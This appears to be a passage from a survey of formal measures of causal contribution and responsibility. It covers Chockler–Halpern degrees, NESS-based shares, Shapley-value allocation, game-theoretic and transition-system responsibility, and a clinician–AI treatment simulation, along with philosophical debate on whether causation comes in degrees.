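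|---|---|---|---|
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | short runs of several agents | follow the policies, except where the test replaces them | policies, information states and noise |
| Datta and colleagues | message logs of simple programs | come from running the code on new values | the code of every program |
| Situation calculus | histories with known rules, including gradual physical change | stay as recorded | the rules of the environment |

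The situation calculus does not use policies, but leaving later actions as recorded amounts to assuming that the agents would have done the same in any case. In the reactor example, one of those actions is fixing the pipe at second 26. Suppose the staff fixed it only because the core had passed 1,000 degrees. Without the cooling failure, they would not have fixed the pipe at second 26, and the core would have reached 1,000 degrees at second 35. The cooling failure would then have brought the overheating forward by 13 seconds, but the overheating would not have depended on it.

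Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, make the assumption about other agents explicit. They connect whether a group caused an outcome to whether it had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone outside the group acts as the causal model prescribes. In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. A detector signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes and prevents a collision. The detector's signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome only because the model prescribes that a distracted driver keeps going. If the driver would have looked up in time, the car would have stopped without the signal.

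An investigator who can question the driver or rerun the agent's policy can check such an assumption. Otherwise, it is better to work out the verdict under each plausible policy and report a cause only if it is a cause under all of them. Lally and colleagues treat uncertainty about the environment similarly. Because they know neither the true causal model nor the noise in the recorded run, they look for policy changes that would have improved the expected result under every model that fits the data.

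## Degrees of causal contribution

A definition of actual cause gives a yes or no answer. If several actions are causes, an investigator may still need to compare how much each one contributed. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many measures for this. They count different things and give different results even for a vote among three people.

### How close an action came to deciding the outcome

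Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how much else would have had to be different before the action mattered. Suppose X = x is a cause of an outcome. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing X would prevent the outcome. The degree of responsibility of X = x is then

1 / (k + 1).

If X = x is not a cause, its degree is 0. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

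If a candidate wins an eleven-voter election 6–5, any of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed the result by switching, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. If the vote is 11–0, five voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch could reverse the result. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, it is 1/501.

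Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, under which each of the eleven voters is a cause. Under the modified definition, no single voter is a cause in the 11–0 vote, but any six together are. Dividing 1 by the size of this joint cause gives 1/6 again. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this second calculation for the basic degree they apply to agents.

Each of two simultaneous fires has a degree of 1/2, because one must be removed before the outcome depends on the other. Suzy's degree for breaking the bottle depends on which situations the modeller allows. Her throw becomes decisive if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Holding a fact fixed is not a change, so k is 0 and her degree is 1. But this requires imagining that Billy, who has perfect aim, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern allow the modeller to exclude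 such unreasonable situations. Billy's throw then has to change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

The degrees show how close each action came to deciding the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. The measure is useful in engineering. If any one of three pumps can keep a plant cool, each has a degree of 1/3 for the cooling, and the plant can survive the failure of any two.

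Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a weakness in their degree of responsibility as a measure of contribution. The only voter in a 1–0 vote and each majority voter in a 100–99 vote all have a degree of 1, although each of the latter shared the decision with 99 others. They also consider a porch that can bear only 999 pounds and collapses because one person dumped 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumped 100. They suggest weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more. But removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse, so no other change is necessary, and both people get a degree of 1 with or without weights.

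Computing the degree is not much harder than finding a cause. The only possible values are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a program can find the right one by binary search. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, though each check can be as hard as the search for a cause.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes a known context. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is its expected value, given what the agent considered possible before acting:

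degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) · dr(M, u),

where the sum runs over all combinations of a causal model M and a context u, and dr is the degree of responsibility that the action would have in each.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fired them has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman considered all ten rifles equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had instead been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

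The same calculation may give a very different result if it uses the agent's beliefs after the event. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying has a 10% chance of causing a cold, so the expected damage is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 10/30, or 1/3, so the expected damage is $100.

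The late braker, which coasts towards the crosswalk and brakes only on arrival, shows the same pattern. Its degree of blame for coasting is 0.40 before the run, the same as its degree of blameworthiness when costs are equal. After a collision, the degree of blame is 2/3, the same as the probability of necessity. The measures agree because coasting has a degree of responsibility of either 0 or 1 in every context.

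Degree of blameworthiness and degree of blame differ when an outcome is overdetermined. Suppose each of two arsonists is certain that the other will burn the house down at the same moment. Neither believes that his own fire changes the probability of the outcome, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, but a degree of blame of 1/2. An investigator who reports "blame" without naming the definition could therefore mean either.

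### Counting the sets in which an action is necessary

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, want a measure that adds up to 1, so that each agent has a share of the causing. They start from the NESS test, which looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set, and count how often an action passes it:

1. List every set of actual actions that was sufficient for the outcome.
2. For each action, count the sets in which it was necessary, meaning that the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.
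3. Divide each action's count by the sum of all the counts.

Suppose a committee has a chair and two ordinary members. A motion passes if the chair votes for it or if both ordinary members do. All three vote for it.

| Sufficient set of votes | Necessary in that set |
|---|---|
| chair | chair |
| chair, first member | chair |
| chair, second member | chair |
| first member, second member | both members |
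| all three | nobody |

The chair's vote is necessary three times and each member's vote once, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(k + 1), gives 1/2 to all three, because the chair's vote becomes decisive once one member switches, and a member's vote becomes decisive once the chair switches. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the measure with an example in which one of three players belongs to both of the smallest groups that could have changed the result, and the formula ignores the second membership.

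Braham and van Hees first tried counting only minimal sufficient sets, in which every action is necessary, because most legal writers state the NESS test that way. They rejected this after considering a committee of five that passes a motion if the first person votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. When all five vote for it, the first person belongs to one minimal set and each of the others belongs to three. The first person therefore gets a share of 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13, even though the first person could have passed the motion alone. Counting every sufficient set in which a person's vote is necessary, whether or not the set is minimal, gives the more plausible shares of 11/23 and 3/23. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives everyone 1/3.

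The new measure also distinguishes the two close votes, giving the only voter in a 1–0 vote a share of 1 and each majority voter in a 100–99 vote a share of 1/100. Chockler and Halpern hoped to separate these cases with the Shapley value, which averages each participant's marginal contribution over all orders in which participants could join. Braham and van Hees instead apply a version of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, to the votes actually cast.

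In this approach, the share of an agent who performs several actions is the sum of the shares of those actions. Quantities are treated the same way, after being divided into equal units. In the earlier example, companies A and B dumped 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms were enough to kill the fish. In units of 20 kilograms, A contributed five and B three. All eight units are interchangeable, so A's share is 5/8 and B's is 3/8. B gets a share even though it is not part of a cause under the modified definition.

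But the shares would also be 5/8 and 3/8 if it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish, so that both companies were necessary, or 50, so that either alone was enough. For quantities of a single substance, the method always divides the outcome in proportion to the amounts, so it shows how much each company added but not whether that made a difference.

The two measures can disagree about whether someone contributed at all. Suppose five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, a proposal needs 51, and the first three vote for it. The first two have 55 votes together and are necessary in every sufficient set, so the third voter's share is 0. The 2001 definition, however, lets us suppose that the second voter switches to "no" and the fourth to "yes". These two changes make the third voter decisive, which gives a degree of 1/3. Braham and van Hees suggest that the third voter may still be blameworthy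 if the proposal was harmful, since only the way the others voted kept this voter from contributing.

### A measure based on information

A third type of measure uses information theory. *What Caused What?* (Albantakis et al., 2019) defines causal strength in bits for networks whose elements update their states step by step. For a single event, one takes the outcome's probability when the event is fixed and all other inputs are random, and divides it by the outcome's probability when every input is random. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the strength of the event's effect. The strength assigned to a group of events includes only the effect the group has beyond that of its parts.

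Two cases from *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (Bernstein, 2017) show how the three types differ. In both, two assassins who do not know about each other shoot the same victim, who dies. In the first, one bullet is enough to kill. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only if both bullets hit. If each assassin independently shoots with probability 1/2, the victim dies with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Fixing one assassin's action as shooting raises these probabilities to 1 and 1/2, so the strength is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits in the first case and log₂(2) = 1 bit in the second.

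| Measure for one assassin's shot | One bullet is enough | Both bullets are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Albantakis and colleagues | 0.42 bits | 1 bit |

None of these measures ranks the first assassin above the second. One could argue for that ranking, however, because each shot was enough to kill in the first case and neither was in the second.

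### How people grade causes

Psychologists have compared Chockler and Halpern's measure with ordinary judgements. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews this work, including experiments that David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan published in 2013. In one common design, participants learn how each member of a team did in a contest, such as a quiz or a cooking show, then rate from 0 to 100 how much each member contributed to the team's result. The experimenters vary the rule for winning: sometimes one high score is enough, and sometimes every member needs one.

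When only one high score is needed and three members achieve it, participants rate each of the three lower than a member who is the only one to succeed. The formula 1/(k + 1) gives 1/3 and 1 for these cases. Illari and colleagues report that a model based on how close each member was to being decisive predicts the ratings well across a range of contests. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, more cautiously calls the agreement qualitative. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan added a second factor to their model, which is how important each member seemed before anyone had acted.

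The formula contains no probabilities, so it cannot reproduce the results of some other experiments. Suppose a player must roll a six and toss heads to win a prize, and does both. Each event was necessary, so each has a degree of 1, but Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found that people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. Later studies found that when either event would have been enough and both happened, people give the higher rating to the more probable event, although each has a degree of 1/2.

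A rating of 50 could also mean that the participant is unsure whether something was a cause. Kevin O'Neill and colleagues (2022) tested this with stories about businesses that dump waste. They varied the number of businesses and whether one was enough to contaminate the site. When there were more businesses, participants gave each one a lower rating but were just as confident. Some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. The intermediate ratings reflected both weak causes and uncertainty.

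These studies are good evidence that people use degrees when they compare causes, but weaker evidence for any particular formula, because the ratings also depend on probabilities, norms, and what the agent intended and foresaw.

### Whether causation has degrees at all

Some philosophers think that all these measures are looking for something that does not exist. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, summarises an argument she published in 2020. It has two premises:

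1. If causal contributions had degrees, there would be several equally plausible criteria for measuring them.
2. These criteria sometimes conflict, and no principle can decide between them.

Sartorio concludes that causal contributions have no degrees. She considers two criteria for comparing them, how close a cause comes to being necessary for the effect and how close it comes to being sufficient. Suppose a cook makes a dish from black beans and cilantro. The beans contribute more by the standard of sufficiency because they make up most of the dish. The cilantro contributes more by the standard of necessity because any kind of bean would have done, but only cilantro gives the dish its distinctive taste. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall. Bernstein's assassins raise the same problem, since a shot is closer to sufficient in the first case and closer to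 necessary in the second.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that degrees of causation can be real even if the criteria for measuring them conflict. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes that no action is right. Theories of causation disagree about whether an overdetermining event is a cause, and nobody gives up causation for that reason. He adds that we have a reason not to deny degrees, because historians, doctors and courts constantly ask which of several causes mattered more. Suppose a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three. Both actions are necessary and neither is sufficient, but it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

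The comparison with ethics answers only part of Sartorio's argument. Utilitarians and Kantians each believe the other side is mistaken about the same question, whereas Sartorio's difficulty is that neither criterion seems mistaken. Demirtas deliberately does not defend a particular measure. To answer Sartorio's second premise, he would need either a reason to prefer one criterion or an account on which several can be right.

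Alex Kaiserman takes a position between the two. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, explain it with the example of Alice and Bob surrounding a tree together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman holds that several events likewise cause an effect together, and that none is more of a cause than another, though one can contribute more to the causing. This clarifies that the degrees are degrees of contribution, but it doesn't by itself answer Sartorio, whose argument is about contributions. Kaiserman responds to the conflict by holding that different measures measure different things, and that none is better than the others apart from its uses.

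Baron and colleagues reject degrees of both causation and contribution. They first criticise an argument that goes from our practices to degrees:

1. Some practice, such as blaming people to different extents for the same harm, is reasonable.
2. It is reasonable only if causation has degrees.
3. Therefore, causation has degrees.

Baron and colleagues accept the first premise and deny the second. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of poison towards a lake. All of the first person's poison reaches the water, but all except a drop of the second person's evaporates. We can blame the first person more because they caused more pollution, without saying that they were more of a cause. If the harm has no amount, as with a death, something else can justify the difference in blame, such as how negligent each person was. In general, whatever makes one action "more of a cause" than another can justify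 the difference in blame directly. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman".

That reply shows only that we could do without degrees. They argue that we should, using their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea, without which there would be no paper, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. The others may be most grateful to the first author and still think that she should do the revisions because she has done the least work, and no single number would support both judgements.

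One might combine the different criteria into an overall ranking. Baron and colleagues argue that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem rules this out. Suppose there are three causes, A, B and C, and three criteria:

| Criterion | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to necessity | A | B | C |
| Closeness to sufficiency | B | C | A |
| Amount of effort | C | A | B |

If we go by the majority of criteria, A ranks above B, B ranks above C, and C ranks above A, so there is no highest cause. Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect when there are at least three options. No method always produces a ranking while meeting four conditions:

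- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The comparison of A with B does not depend on how either compares with C.
- No single criterion always determines the result.

The theorem applies when the criteria supply only an order. If each criterion has a numerical scale and someone decides how to convert one scale into another, a weighted sum of the scores satisfies all four conditions. An overall degree is therefore still possible, but it requires deciding how much closeness to necessity is equivalent to a given amount of closeness to sufficiency. Baron and colleagues' example suggests that this decision would depend on the purpose.

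Illari and colleagues accept that the measures can conflict but deny that degrees must be unique to be useful. Nutrition researchers, for example, use several competing scores for diet quality yet agree that a poor diet causes disease. Illari and colleagues focus on single cases, where Baron and colleagues reject degrees, rather than on general claims such as the effect of smoking on cancer. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar falls too low one morning may find dozens of causes, including exercise the day before, breakfast and the insulin dose. To prevent a repeat, the person needs to know which of them mattered most. Illari and colleagues also cite a study covering 16 subjects, in which people chose better when they saw only the causal information relevant to the decision. When they saw the most complex causal models, they chose no better than with no information.

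Baron and colleagues accept that closeness to necessity, closeness to sufficiency and amounts of harm are real quantities that come in degrees. Illari and colleagues accept that there are several such quantities and that none of them can settle moral responsibility. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call these quantities degrees of causation. An investigator can avoid that dispute by reporting the quantity itself. "Five other voters would have had to switch" is clearer than "this voter was one-sixth responsible", and readers are less likely to treat the number as a share of the blame.

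### Whether responsibility should be proportional to contribution

Bernstein discusses a principle she calls Proportionality, which holds that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportional to the agent's actual causal contribution to it. The assassins in her two cases have the same intentions and do the same thing. If the victim's hardiness, which they don't control, changes their contributions, then under Proportionality it also changes their responsibility. Some people will find this hard to accept. Bernstein calls it proportionality luck, and it extends a familiar kind of moral luck, in which one of two equally careless drivers happens to kill a pedestrian.

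The conflict between the criteria also affects the principle. If contribution is closeness to sufficiency, the assassins are more responsible when one bullet is enough, but if it is closeness to necessity, they are more responsible when both are necessary. Bernstein concludes that the principle is indeterminate, because nothing specifies which causal relation it refers to.

Some philosophers would resolve this in favour of sufficiency. Suppose a company dumps enough poison into a river to kill the fish, and then a second and a third company do the same. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the first company's degree falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/3, although it has done nothing differently. If responsibility followed that number, a polluter could reduce its responsibility by inviting others to pollute. Closeness to sufficiency stays the same when further independent polluters arrive. On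 this view, people are drawn to the opposite answer about the assassins because, when both bullets are necessary, either assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting, and failing to save the victim deserves extra blame.

This is a plausible way to separate two considerations, and an investigator can measure the second with the scope of agency. But sufficiency always depends on the circumstances. If the other assassin's shot counts as part of the circumstances, each shot was sufficient even for the hardy victim, and the difference between the cases disappears. Also, not everyone shares the intuition about adding more agents. Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button that is enough to kill the victim, and reports that many people think the large number reduces each one's responsibility. The ratings in the team experiments fall in the same way, although participants there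 judged contributions to a success, not blame for a death.

Demirtas argues that one can believe in degrees of causation without accepting Proportionality. Suppose ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber. All ten are needed and each does everything possible, but one is stronger than the rest. It seems wrong to give the strongest more praise. Degrees of causation imply that the strongest deserves more only if we also assume that strength determines contribution and that praise is proportional to contribution. One can reject either assumption and still hold that causation comes in degrees.

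Braham and van Hees also distinguish an agent's share of causal contribution from the agent's degree of responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war. A senior officer is present and says nothing, although the soldiers would have obeyed an order from him to stop. The order and the silence were both necessary, so each officer has a share of 1/2. But the senior officer is clearly more responsible, because he had the authority to prevent the killing.

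## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Braham and van Hees divide the whole of an outcome among the actions that contributed to it. If chance played a part, some of the risk may have been unavoidable, and it seems wrong to hold anyone responsible for that. The Shapley value can divide any total, so an investigator can first subtract the unavoidable risk and then divide the rest. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) explains that Lloyd Shapley's method, published in 1953, was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together.

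### The Shapley value

The method needs a number v(J) for every coalition J, meaning every subset of the participants, including the empty one. Imagine the participants joining one at a time. Each newcomer changes the value by some amount, its marginal contribution, which can depend on who has already joined. A participant's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. For participant i out of n,

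Sh(i) = Σ [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] · [v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions J that do not contain i, and |J| is the number of members. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i.

For the committee that passes a motion if the chair or both ordinary members vote for it, v(J) is 1 if the votes in J are enough and 0 otherwise. The three members can join in six orders. The chair's vote is decisive in the four where the chair joins first or second. Each ordinary member's vote is decisive in only one, where that member joins after the other and before the chair. The Shapley value therefore gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Braham and van Hees's measure gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 because it counts every sufficient set equally, while the Shapley value weights each set by the number of orders that produce it.

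The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from a few axioms. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use four of them. Applied to responsibility, they mean the following:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total. No avoidable risk goes unassigned, and nobody answers for risk that was unavoidable.
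- **Symmetry.** Two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares, even if one meant harm and the other was careless.
- **Null player.** An agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, whatever it was trying to do.
- **Monotonicity.** An agent's share depends only on its marginal contributions. If all of these stay the same or rise, the share cannot fall.

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that no other method of division satisfies all four. But the axioms apply only after someone has chosen v, and the main approaches to responsibility differ in that choice.

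### Two cars on an icy road

In Mu and Najib's example, two cars approach a junction in snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither brakes, so they crash.

Mu and Najib let v(J) be the lowest probability of a crash when the cars in J act as they did and the others do whatever is best for preventing it:

| Cars that act as they did | Cars that brake instead | Probability of a crash |
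|---|---|---|
| neither | both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| first | second | 0.60 |
| second | first | 0.20 |
| both | neither | 1 |

With two cars there are only two orders. If the first car joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.60, and the second car then raises it to 1. If the second car joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.20, and the first car adds the remaining 0.80. The shares are

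- first car: ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.64
- second car: ½ × 0.08 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.24

They add up to 0.88, the difference between the actual risk of 1 and the unavoidable risk of 0.12. With a single agent, the same calculation gives Pπ − Pmin, which is the degree of blameworthiness when costs are equal.

The car with the better brakes bears more responsibility because its braking would have prevented more. If a car's own brakes fail with probability p and the other's with probability q, its share is ½(1 − p)(1 + q). A second car with perfect brakes would have a share of 0.60, and the first car's would fall to 0.40. If the second car's brakes did not work, its share would be 0 and the first car's would rise to 0.80. A share of 0 is reasonable if the brakes broke without warning, but much less reasonable if the owner knew for months that they were failing, since neglect would then reduce the owner's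 share and increase someone else's. To count the neglect, the model has to start earlier and include the decision not to repair the brakes.

These shares also describe the risk before the crash, not what braking would have done on this occasion. If an investigator later finds that the first car was on ice and could not have stopped, but that the second car's tyres would have gripped the road, then p is 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, and the shares become 0 and 1.

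Mu and Najib need the assumption about the other cars because a coalition's actions do not determine what everyone else does. They justify it by supposing that all the agents would, in hindsight, have preferred to avoid the outcome. The assumption keeps careful agents from being held responsible. If the second car had braked and the first had not, the first car's share would be 0.48 and the second's would be 0. If both had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be 0. But the assumption is unrealistic if, for example, the second driver was asleep and would not have braked in any case. That car is then better treated as part of the environment. The first car's braking would have cut the risk from 1 to 0.20, so its share would be 0.80 instead of 0.64.

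An agent's share also depends on how the outcome is described. Widening an avoidable outcome to include more cases can lower the share, although Mu and Najib state that it never does. Suppose Ann breaks a window and Ben breaks a door. Ann's share for "the window is broken" is 1. For the wider outcome "the window or the door is broken", either act is enough, so Ann and Ben get 1/2 each.

### What a group could have prevented

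*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* bases responsibility on groups instead of probabilities. It represents events as a game tree that also records what each player knows at each move, and it defines three kinds of responsibility. For each kind, a group is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome and no smaller group within it could have. The members of a group share what they know.

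- **Forward responsibility** concerns the game as a whole, before anyone moves. The group has a strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the other players and chance do.
- **Strategic backward responsibility** concerns one course of events. At some point in it, the group could have guaranteed a different outcome, given what its members knew then.
- **Causal backward responsibility** holds the other players' strategies and the actual results of chance fixed. The group could have avoided the outcome by acting differently, whether or not it knew this.

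To get individual shares, v(J) is 1 if J contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and each player receives its Shapley value.

Suppose a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 loaded the gun, but guard 3 sees everything. Guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner.

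| Kind of responsibility | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 would have fired anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 was finishing the others' job | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

At the start, saving the prisoner requires guard 3 and one of the others, so the shares are the same as in the committee. By the time guard 3 acts, guard 3 alone can save the prisoner. In the last row, guard 3 would have held fire if guard 1 had not loaded and guard 2 had not fired, so guard 1 could have saved the prisoner by leaving the gun unloaded.

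The two backward notions, strategic and causal, can assign different shares when agents have incomplete knowledge. Suppose a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but no marksman knows which. They could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only if all ten had held their fire, so each has a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullets has a causal share of 1. These shares equal Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively.

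The causal shares also depend on how people would have responded to each other. Suppose three accident victims each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Only the first helps. If the other three would not have helped whatever anyone else did, any two of them could have saved the remaining two victims, and each has a share of 1/3. If instead the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third could have saved everyone by helping, so the third's share rises to 2/3 and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

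### Suzy and Billy again

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* proves that causal backward responsibility is the but-for test applied to groups. This test gives a different result from the Halpern–Pearl account when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have survived only if neither child had thrown, so the pair is the only responsible group, and each child has a share of 1/2. Under the Halpern–Pearl account, Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

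The argument for equal shares is that responsibility should depend on what agents do. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition singles out Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, which Billy did not choose and which followed from the timing of the throws. Baier and colleagues add in their survey that both children acted the same way on the same information. If they had been assassins shooting at a person, few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second.

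This is a good reason to judge the two equally, but it does not show that Billy helped to break the bottle. An attempted murderer can be as wicked as a successful one without having killed anybody. The equal split is much harder to accept if we suppose that Billy would have thrown only if Suzy had not. Suzy throws, so Billy does not. She still could not have saved the bottle alone, because Billy would have thrown if she had not, so the smallest group that could have saved it is again the pair. Billy's causal share is therefore still 1/2, even though he did not throw.

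### Backward responsibility for a failed run

Engineers face a similar problem when a program that checks a design finds a run that breaks a rule. The run may be thousands of steps long, and they want to know which parts of the system to look at. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, apply the Shapley value to such runs. A transition system is a model with states and possible transitions between them, but no probabilities. Each participant controls the choices in one or more states. For a coalition C, the method works as follows:

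1. In every state on the failed run that C does not control, delete all transitions except the one that the run took.
2. Let C choose freely in its own states.
3. Decide what happens in states that are neither on the run nor under C's control. The pessimistic reading assumes that choices there work against the rule. The optimistic reading assumes that they help to satisfy it.
4. Set v(C) to 1 if C can now guarantee that the system follows the rule, and to 0 otherwise.

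An example from Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, shows why the third step matters. Rebeca fits a window and chooses ordinary glass over rock-proof glass. Ada throws a rock and breaks it. Julia could also have thrown a rock, but the window broke before she did anything. Treating these three decisions as the only ones gives:

| Reading | Rebeca | Ada | Julia |
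|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the pessimistic reading, Julia throws if Ada does not, so Ada can save the window only with Julia's help, while Rebeca, the window fitter, could have saved it alone. In the optimistic reading, Julia does not throw, so Ada could also have saved it alone. Under the pessimistic reading, Ada, whose rock broke the window, gets the same share of responsibility as Julia, who threw nothing, and Rebeca gets most of it. These shares are useful for deciding what glass to install next time, but they are a poor guide to who should pay. If the investigator knows Julia's intentions, they can use those instead of either reading.

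The optimistic reading can give positive shares only to states on the failed run. For rules of the form "never reach a bad state", it also gives all the responsible states the same share when every state is a separate participant. The pessimistic reading distinguishes more finely between states but takes more computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added participant.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues tested their method on a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges and about 1.7 million states. In the model, the laboratory could report more samples as clean than really were clean. Dividing the model into its components and the actions they share gave 53 participants, and so about 9 × 10¹⁵ coalitions. Checking every coalition is practical only up to roughly 30 participants, so the program began with large blocks of participants and split only those that could change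 the result. In less than 30 seconds, it found that centrifuge 5 and the scheduler each had responsibility 1/2 and the other participants had none. The code for centrifuge 5 had "≤" instead of "=", so the centrifuge could stop a test before three minutes had passed.

The method narrowed 53 candidates down to two, which is useful for debugging. But it gave the two equal shares of responsibility, even though only one was faulty. The scheduler worked as intended, and it has a share only because it could have avoided the error by never sending centrifuge 5 a sample. To identify the faulty component, an investigator would have to compare each one with its specification, as Datta and colleagues do.

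### How an effect passes through other agents

The methods so far divide responsibility for an outcome among everyone who acted. Another approach divides the effect of a single action according to how it reached the outcome. In a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. At step 10, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation and the clinician agreed. Had the clinician overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Some of that improvement would have come from the patient's changed condition and some from different later decisions.

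To separate the two effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add an artificial case between the actual run and the alternative. In this case, the action at step 10 stays as it was, but the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made after the override. The probability of success is then about 0.374, which is the effect through the agents' later actions and 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, is the effect through the patient's state.

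Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part with the Shapley value. For each coalition, the members act as they would have after the override, and the other agents repeat their recorded actions. About 26.5% of the total effect goes through the AI's later actions and 19.1% through the clinician's. They suggest that clinicians should foresee how their decisions affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. On that view, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for the action, which is the 19.1% plus the remaining 54.4% that goes through neither agent's later actions.

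The figure of 73.5% is the part of one decision's effect that did not pass through the AI's later decisions. It does not mean that the clinician caused 73.5% of the treatment's failure. Using it to measure blame assumes that the clinician could foresee all of that part and none of the rest. The figure also relies on an assumption about the noise, similar to the threshold equation in the small car model.

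The split between agents and environment also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the drug works only with a follow-up treatment, which the AI would have recommended only after the override. In the intermediate case, the patient gets the follow-up treatment without the drug. This does nothing, so the method credits the whole effect to the patient's state. If the method instead changed the drug first and left the later decisions as recorded, that change would do nothing, and the whole effect would go to the agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to average over such orders when they divide the agents' part, but not when they make this first split.

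A larger test covered 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, each with an effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, as the efficiency property requires. The clinician's share fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted its recommendations.

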